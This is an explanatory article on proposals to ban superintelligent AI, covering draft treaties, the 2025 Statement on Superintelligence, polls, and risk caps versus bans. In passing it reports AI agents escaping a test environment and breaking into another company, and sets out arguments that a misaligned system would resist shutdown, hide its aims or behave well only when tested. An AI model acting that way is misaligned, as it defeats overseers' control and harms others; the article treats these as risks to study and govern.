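# Banning the Development of Superintelligence: Proposals, Precedents and Objections

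## What does it mean to ban superintelligence?

A superintelligence ban is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid building artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans. No government has enacted one. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the early 2000s over whether people could keep control of machines that improve themselves, but the question reached legislatures only recently. In September 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to outlaw superintelligent AI. The best-known wording comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

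### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute similarly uses it for AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system must be broad to qualify, which rules out programs like AlphaZero, the Google system that in 2017 taught itself the board game Go and passed human ability within hours. It must also outperform the best people in each field, including science, strategy and persuasion, rather than just the average person.

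Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks, is expected to come before superintelligence. Many researchers doubt that AI would stay at that level for long. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that people can usually extend and improve a technology once they have it, especially when the technology can help with the design. An AGI could do AI research, and its owners could run thousands of copies. Advocates of a ban worry most that superintelligence will arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. Some of them want to ban recursive self-improvement as well.

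Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, so the systems it covers change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in March 2023. In late 2026, the term covers models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These models are all neural networks, which are in effect enormous formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, software feeds the network text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Developers then have the model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training is called the training compute. Engineers' rule of thumb is that the first stage takes six operations per parameter for each text fragment, so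 for a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, that stage takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100, a specialised AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. One chip would need about 570 years for that training run. Ten thousand would need three weeks at peak speed, but closer to two months in practice, because real runs reach well under half the peak. A developer at the frontier therefore needs a large supply of electricity and a warehouse of expensive chips, which few companies can make. People who want to restrict AI often focus on compute because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. As early as 2023, the Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute as a proxy for how powerful a model is. The proxy is imperfect, since better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations.

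### The danger, and the doubts about it

The fear of losing control begins with how developers make these systems. They shape a model's behaviour through training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and test afterwards whether they got what they wanted. Getting a system to pursue what people intend is called the alignment problem. With a weak system, a mistake usually shows, so engineers can correct it. Bostrom argues that this may not work with a superintelligence, even one without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, and if it were clever enough, it would hide this until nobody could stop it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would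 also surpass them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" could follow and leave very little time to notice a mistake.

Something like a small-scale loss of control has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible without cheating, so it looks more like they were persisting with a badly set task than trying to gain power. The incident still shows that isolation can fail, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, but said that Anthropic had no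 plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Solving alignment would leave other dangers in place. An obedient system carries out bad orders too, and researchers worry that people might use AI to design a virus that is both lethal and highly contagious. Superintelligence could also concentrate power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company with a superintelligence might need none of them, and some researchers think such a regime could last indefinitely.

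Skeptics reject different parts of this argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. The economist Robin Hanson finds the intelligence explosion implausible because a single AI would have to become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined. Others, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, regard the whole scenario as science fiction that distracts from the harm AI already does. Some people accept that the danger is real but still don't want to give up the technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, sees the risk as a reason to proceed with "due caution".

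### Where AI stands in late 2026

How urgent a ban looks depends partly on how close superintelligence is. The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's probability of success as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success.

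METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put that horizon at around 50 minutes for the leading models of March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the 2025 figure, since a 40-hour week is 48 times as long as 50 minutes, which makes between five and six doublings in twenty months, or one about every 3.6 months. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed in between.

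These hours measure how long the tasks take a person. An AI agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The people METR times are new to each project, as a new hire would be, so someone who knew the project would need less time. The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

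More importantly, success on tidy, checkable tasks has so far carried over only partly to other work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved within a year from clearly below METR's bar to around it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies, and finds the extrapolations too long by factors of 33 and 41 at a success rate of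 80 percent. That counts heavily against reading the METR trend as a countdown to superintelligence, but less against the trend itself, which METR never offered as a measure of all work.

So nothing on the market in late 2026 is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition or the institute's. But AI is now speeding up the work on AI. In another METR study that November, which was heavily redacted, the evaluators concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America notes. Naam objects that outsiders can hardly check this, and Anthropic concedes that its redactions make checking harder.

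### Ban, cap and pause

Suppose a company wants to train a system that may turn out to be superintelligent, and the best available estimate puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5 percent. A risk cap of 1 percent would allow the project, but a categorical prohibition would not, because it forbids the activity however low the risk is in a particular case.

Under a cap on the probability of catastrophe, people will argue about who estimates that probability, by what method, and whether anyone can produce a believable number for an event that has never occurred. Under a ban, they will argue about which projects count as building superintelligence, which is hard to write into law. In practice the two rules can be similar. If the cap is very low and no developer can show that a project stays below it, the cap works as a ban for as long as that remains true. A ban allows none of the forbidden activity,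 but it doesn't reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero, because somebody may break it.

A ban can also be permanent or conditional. The 2025 statement proposes a conditional ban, which could not be lifted until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The statement is very short, though, and leaves open who would decide whether the consensus is broad or the support strong. A strict enough reading of either condition would make the ban effectively permanent. A permanent ban has no such conditions, and ending it would mean repealing the law or leaving the treaty.

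A ban could take the form of a national statute or an international treaty. A statute binds people and companies within one country's jurisdiction, where prosecutors and courts can enforce it, but it doesn't bind laboratories abroad. A treaty binds the states that join it, which normally carry it out by passing their own statutes. Unlike a statute alone, a treaty needs some way for governments to check on one another. The September 2026 bills in London and Washington are proposed statutes. The 2025 statement doesn't specify either instrument, though one signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as a call for a global ban.

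The same signatory distinguishes the proposed ban from the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. People still confuse the two, partly because the Future of Life Institute was behind both. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

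That pause would have stopped the next generation of models, which no one took to be superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence would, at least in principle, leave ordinary AI development alone and forbid only development beyond some further line. The pause had a fixed minimum length, whereas a conditional ban lasts until its conditions are met, which could take two years or fifty. The letter was addressed mainly to the laboratories, which were free to ignore it and did. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Bill Gates had declined to sign because he didn't think asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, complained at the time that the letter asked for too little. He thought alignment might take decades to solve and wanted a halt with no end date.

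## Who has called for a ban, and what did they ask for?

In TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide, indefinite halt to training frontier models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computer clusters used for this training, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained only for biology and never on text from the internet, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters even slightly.

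Such a halt covers far more than superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued that it had to be this broad because nobody can calculate where the dangerous threshold lies, so a laboratory might cross it without noticing. He also thought engineers could not learn by trial and error, since the first serious failure would kill everyone. The article gives no criteria for ending the halt. It became notorious for suggesting that states be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Two days after it appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect anyone to adopt the plan.

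### From a halt to a draft treaty

Later in 2023 Andrea Miotti, the founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, co-wrote a draft treaty that put a similar idea into legal articles. It would forbid states and companies from developing, possessing or using any AI system above a limit of 10²⁴ operations, for civilian or military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, developers could continue if they showed that they were following safety rules. Ten thousand H100 chips at peak speed would reach the upper limit in about 28 hours, and the 200-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 18 times as much computing as the limit allows. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however little computing they take. Member states would review the limit every year, and a new international agency could lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely.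 The 2025 statement does not assign that kind of decision to anyone.

ControlAI's own plan, *A Narrow Path*, followed in October 2024. Countries would first create national laws and institutions strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international oversight that could survive rivalry between states, and use the time to develop a science of controllable AI, including ways to measure intelligence. The measures are meant to hold for 20 years, but the plan does not make superintelligence legal after that. Miotti also argued against self-improving AI in a Future of Life Institute interview about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

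Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wanted to stop earlier, before AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. An AI that excels at only one task, or that is general but needs constant human direction, would remain legal as a "tool". He proposes hard caps on the computing used to train models and also on the computing used to run them, because a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people is hard to supervise even if it is no more intelligent. Governments would enforce the caps through law and security features built into chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if they had not been careless.

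Much of this could start without a treaty, since only a few companies make the specialised chips. An international agency might come later, and *Keep the Future Human* would let it lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it once safety guarantees become provable. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, so this requirement would probably keep the cap in place for a long time.

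In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the most detailed of these texts. The draft's first article would bar states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, and require them to prevent it within their borders. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft relies on numerical limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

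The draft limits a training run to 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model to 10²³, which closes a loophole. States would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to international monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at peak speed they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The figures are the drafters' guesses, and the chip limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe. Officials could change the limits, and the new agency's council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. The draft gives no date or test for ending the ban as a whole. MIRI published its own version two months later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

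### The Statement on Superintelligence

By contrast, the statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 gives few details. Its single operative sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers can do the work safely and keep control of the result, and the public firmly supports it. Neither condition alone would be enough to lift the ban. In a short preamble, the institute says it wants to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

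The organisers' texts differ on what the sentence covers. Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble says it must "significantly" outperform them at "essentially all" such tasks. The press release's looser definition would bring the ban into force earlier. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts want to ban superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says there that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the sentence, because the ban would end once the work is safe, which makes it a safety requirement too.

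The signatories are an unusually mixed group. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, and several evangelical leaders. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reports that eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed.

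The number of signatures grew quickly. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 on the day of the launch, and the Future of Life Institute had over 15,000 by that evening. The count passed 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures. It says it confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. Some signatures came through other groups, including 5,000 from the campaign organisation Ekō. The total reflects how well the organisers reached people who already agreed, so the range of signatories is better evidence of support.

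### What the poll found

The institute also commissioned a survey of public opinion from Bryson Gillette Insights, which questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific discovery, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They also read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Finally, they read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

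Asked how developers should proceed, 30 percent of respondents said never to build superhuman AI, and 34 percent said to build it only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Together they make up the 64 percent that the institute reports. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", and roughly 11 percent favoured leaving it to normal business processes. Most of the rest fell in between.

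The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) equates the 5 percent with support for the status quo, and Tegmark concluded from it that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because leaving development to normal business processes is arguably what happens now, so support for the status quo could be as high as 16 percent. The 64 percent also combines two positions, and nearly half of it comes from people who want a permanent ban, which the statement doesn't propose. The line about months or weeks, which researchers dispute, may have pushed some answers towards caution.

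Still, wording alone does not easily explain a gap as wide as 64 to 16 percent. The opposition does not seem to come from ignorance either, since 72 percent of respondents who scored well on a test of what AI can already do were in the cautious group, compared with 49 percent of those who scored badly. Among people who work in AI, however, 52 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI.

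In a later poll of 1,007 likely US voters, however, most preferred measures for deploying advanced AI safely over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which describes the June 2026 poll. The two results are compatible if many people who say "not until it is safe" have something like drug approval in mind. In the 2025 survey, 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many supported testing AI like pharmaceuticals.

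### Would anyone sign the detailed version?

The best-known objection to the statement came from Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. He argued that any version of the policy specific enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

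Ball explained why in a podcast debate with Tegmark, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. A legislature would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expects any definition to cover systems people would want. His example is an AI that has largely solved mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He thinks such a system will probably exist by around 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. Researchers would also have to find out whether superintelligence is safe, and Ball doesn't believe they can do that without building at least large parts of it. He argues that under a ban only a specially licensed group could try, which would create a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps held by a cartel of governments, if governments cooperated at all.

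Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He was troubled by the safety condition because of the research needed to meet it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised, because he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

Defenders of the statement replied that people can agree on an aim before they agree on the means. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a vague declaration shows how many people care, and that specialists can then draw up plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

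In the debate Tegmark went further and said the law needn't define superintelligence at all. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system wouldn't help terrorists make biological weapons and that people could keep it under control, much as drug companies have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. He also cited the risk cap for nuclear reactors, whose builders have to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball remarked that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark didn't dispute it. Tegmark's approach avoids having to define superintelligence, but it replaces the categorical prohibition with a different kind of rule.

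Ball had doubts about licensing too. Aviation regulators can check a turbine blade against a known standard, but nobody has comparable standards for a system that can attempt almost any task. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use a powerful regulator to block useful competition.

Ball is right that the statement is far from a law. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would require a business with 17 H100s in one building to accept international monitoring, which most of the 134,000 signatories probably did not have in mind. Their signatures therefore can't count as support for any particular treaty. But an unpleasant policy may still be better than the alternative. Mowshowitz replies that Ball's position means letting someone build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, which would also be unpleasant to endorse. He adds that critics who think superintelligence is many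 years away should expect a ban to have very little downside until then.

### Red lines and later calls

Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a separate appeal that is easily confused with the statement. It came out the month before, on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it at first, including 10 Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it.

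The organisers suggest examples but endorse none, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. A red line on uses might bar governments from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or from using it for mass surveillance. A red line on behaviours might rule out AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Many of these rules would apply to the models of 2025, whereas the statement concerns systems that don't exist yet. A company could also build a superintelligence without crossing any red line on uses, as long as nobody used it for a forbidden purpose. Only a red line on a capability that developers need to build superintelligence, such as self-improvement, would come close to the statement's proposal. The US government rejected international control of AI within days of the appeal, and there was still no agreement in early December 2026.

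In March 2026 a coalition that included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which appears on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*. The declaration repeats the statement's prohibition and both its conditions, and adds that developers must not design AI to replicate or improve itself autonomously. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the US bill that followed in September.

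In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). They proposed slowing research, making the laboratories disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries. A date is much easier to apply than a test of scientific consensus, but it could arrive before anyone has solved alignment.

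The table sets out the main calls from 2023 to 2025.

| Date | Author | What it would ban | Duration | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky, in TIME | New large training runs; large AI clusters | Indefinite | Multinational agreements |
| 2023 | Miotti and co-author | AI above 10²⁴ operations; AGI and superintelligence at any size | Until an agency has compelling evidence of safety | Treaty |
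| October 2024 | ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | At least 20 years | National laws, then international institutions |
| March 2025 | Aguirre | AI above caps on computing, to prevent AGI and superintelligence | Until safety is provable | National law and chip security, then international agreement |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence; training runs above 10²⁴ operations | No end date | Treaty with its own agency |
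| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours still to be chosen | Not stated | International agreement by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |

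## Why forbid the activity instead of capping the probability of catastrophe?

Governments seldom ban dangerous industries. They let companies run nuclear plants and fly airliners as long as the risk stays below a limit. The case for banning superintelligence instead depends on how well anyone can estimate its risk, and on what regulators should do if no one can.

A risk cap permits a project if its probability of causing a catastrophe is below a legal limit, so the regulator must estimate that probability. Under a categorical prohibition, the regulator must instead decide whether the project belongs to a forbidden class.

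Both a cap and a ban can let dangerous projects through or stop safe ones. A cap does this when the estimated probability of catastrophe is too low or too high, and a ban does it when the forbidden class is badly drawn. Inspectors could fairly easily recognise a violation of a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but that class matches the danger only loosely. A ban on "superintelligence" would match the danger much better, but violations would be much harder to recognise.

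### What experts think the probability is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 percent of those contacted took part, for a total of 2,778. Random subsets of respondents received differently worded questions, to test how much the wording mattered.

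One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Another 661 respondents estimated the probability of this happening through a failure to control AI, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent. Among 655 others, who were asked only about the next 100 years, the median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent. Still, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

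These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction by AI from any cause, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably chose round numbers, but a regulator could hardly base a decision on estimates this sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's wording. They also note that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

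Later estimates have not converged. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject also gave an average estimate of about 50 percent before it began, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

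The most extreme estimates are even further apart. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99 percent, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the low estimates, though people who study a danger for a living may also overestimate it. Even one person can give very different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments 10 percent over 20 years, and also that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

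### What a cap would do with these numbers

The table shows what a cap would do if a regulator adopted each of these figures in turn as its estimate of p. It is only a rough guide, because the figures cover different periods and apply to AI as a whole rather than to one project.

| Estimate | p | Limit of 10% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Effectively zero | Permit | Permit | Permit |
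| Metaculus, AI's share | About 3% | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
| Grace and colleagues, median | 5% | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
| Grace and colleagues, mean | 16.2% | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Irving | About 50% | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Yampolskiy | 99% | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

With a limit of 10 percent, the same survey leads to opposite decisions depending on whether the regulator uses the median or the mean.

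Limits in other industries are much lower. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the British nuclear standard, under which a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If the survey's 5 percent risk over 100 years were entirely a risk of extinction and spread evenly over that time, everyone's risk of death from it would be about 0.05 percent a year, five times the upper limit and 500 times the lower one. The risk over the century would have to be below about 1 percent to get under the upper limit.

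For American aircraft, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A century has about 876,000 hours, so an AI system that ran continuously for a century at that standard would have a total risk of about 0.09 percent. The survey's median estimate is more than 50 times as high.

These comparisons are lenient, because a plane crash doesn't kill everybody. British safety regulators consider an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if they expect it to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Many such standards lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Extending that rule to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, which no one could verify.

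A cap set at the risk limits used in other industries would stop superintelligence unless the regulator accepted the most optimistic risk estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for prohibition on the grounds that governments already take strict measures against dangers that are far less deadly than extinction and hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent.

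A society might still choose a higher limit for AI because it expects AI to bring more benefit. In the simplest calculation, B is the benefit if the project goes well, D is the damage if it goes badly, and p is the probability that it goes badly. Forbidding the project is better when p is greater than B/(B + D). The limit should be about 0.1 percent if the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, and 10 percent if it is nine times the benefit. People who agree about p can therefore disagree about whether to forbid the project, because they weigh the benefit and damage differently.

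Who makes the estimate also matters. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent, the cap is 1 percent, and each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of honestly estimating a risk below the cap. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A single regulator with the same skill would make this mistake only 20 percent of the time, which is a good reason not to let companies apply a cap to themselves.

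### When a fixed rule works better

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules and standards in a 1992 article. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what drivers may do. A law against driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was excessive. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. Kaplow concluded that a rule tends to be worth the effort when similar cases come up often, whereas a standard suits conduct that is rare and varied.

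By that test, superintelligence seems to call for a standard, since only a handful of companies could attempt it and their projects would differ. But an ordinary standard relies on a court to examine what happened and punish whoever was at fault, which would be impossible after an extinction. Someone has to judge the project before it starts, without the evidence that normally makes a standard more accurate.

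A ban can also be a standard, though, as "no superintelligence" is until someone defines the term. A cap resembles a rule in that its limit, L, is an exact number, but the probability p remains a matter of judgement in each case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is much closer to a pure rule. The number is a guess, and the paper sets it low on the grounds that too high a limit would do far more harm than stopping some safe models.

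American food law shows how a ban that ignores the size of a risk can become too strict over time. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, so the ban came to cover negligible risks. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a similar clause on colourings allowed no exceptions, even for a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996 and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm for them instead, but the clause still governs additives. It came to look absurd because scientists could estimate the risks and some were tiny. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence are far higher and far less certain, so the precedent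 is only weak evidence against a ban. A limit on computing power would instead become too lax as algorithms improve.

### The case for caps

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI make the fullest case for risk limits. A risk limit concerns the harm itself, while computing power and capabilities are only proxies for it. Regulators can express the danger from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend safety money where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company that has built an impressive model to decide that the risk was acceptable after all. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it doesn't go out of date when better ones appear.

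They concede that the risk is extremely hard to estimate, and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using the limit mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. A regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Researchers then model how a capability could lead to harm. For example, if a model can explain how to obtain a biological weapon, they estimate how many people would try and how many deaths would likely result. The trigger is set at the capability where the modelled risk crosses the limit. Training compute only identifies which models are worth examining, and even the risk limit is just one input to the decision.

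Governments and companies have since adopted the proxies without capping the probability of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and duties for the developers of such models took effect in August 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It makes large developers publish how they assess the risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

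OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at its highest capability threshold, "critical", until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out critical hacking capabilities in one of its models. Bilge adds that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, but the framework has a clear weakness, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, measures its own models against it and decides what to do when one crosses it.

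An outside regulator could remedy that, but might still lack good evidence. *Position* (2026) argues that governments now demand proof of things that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden goals. A model might behave well because it recognises a test. The paper also argues that researchers who study the inside of neural networks can't yet provide that proof. If this is right, the estimate of p under a cap will consist largely of expert opinion, which varied widely in the surveys.

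### Does a ban avoid estimating risk?

Inspectors can enforce a ban by deciding whether a project belongs to the forbidden class, without estimating its probability of catastrophe. But someone still has to choose that class, and the reason for choosing superintelligence over chess programs is a judgement about risk.

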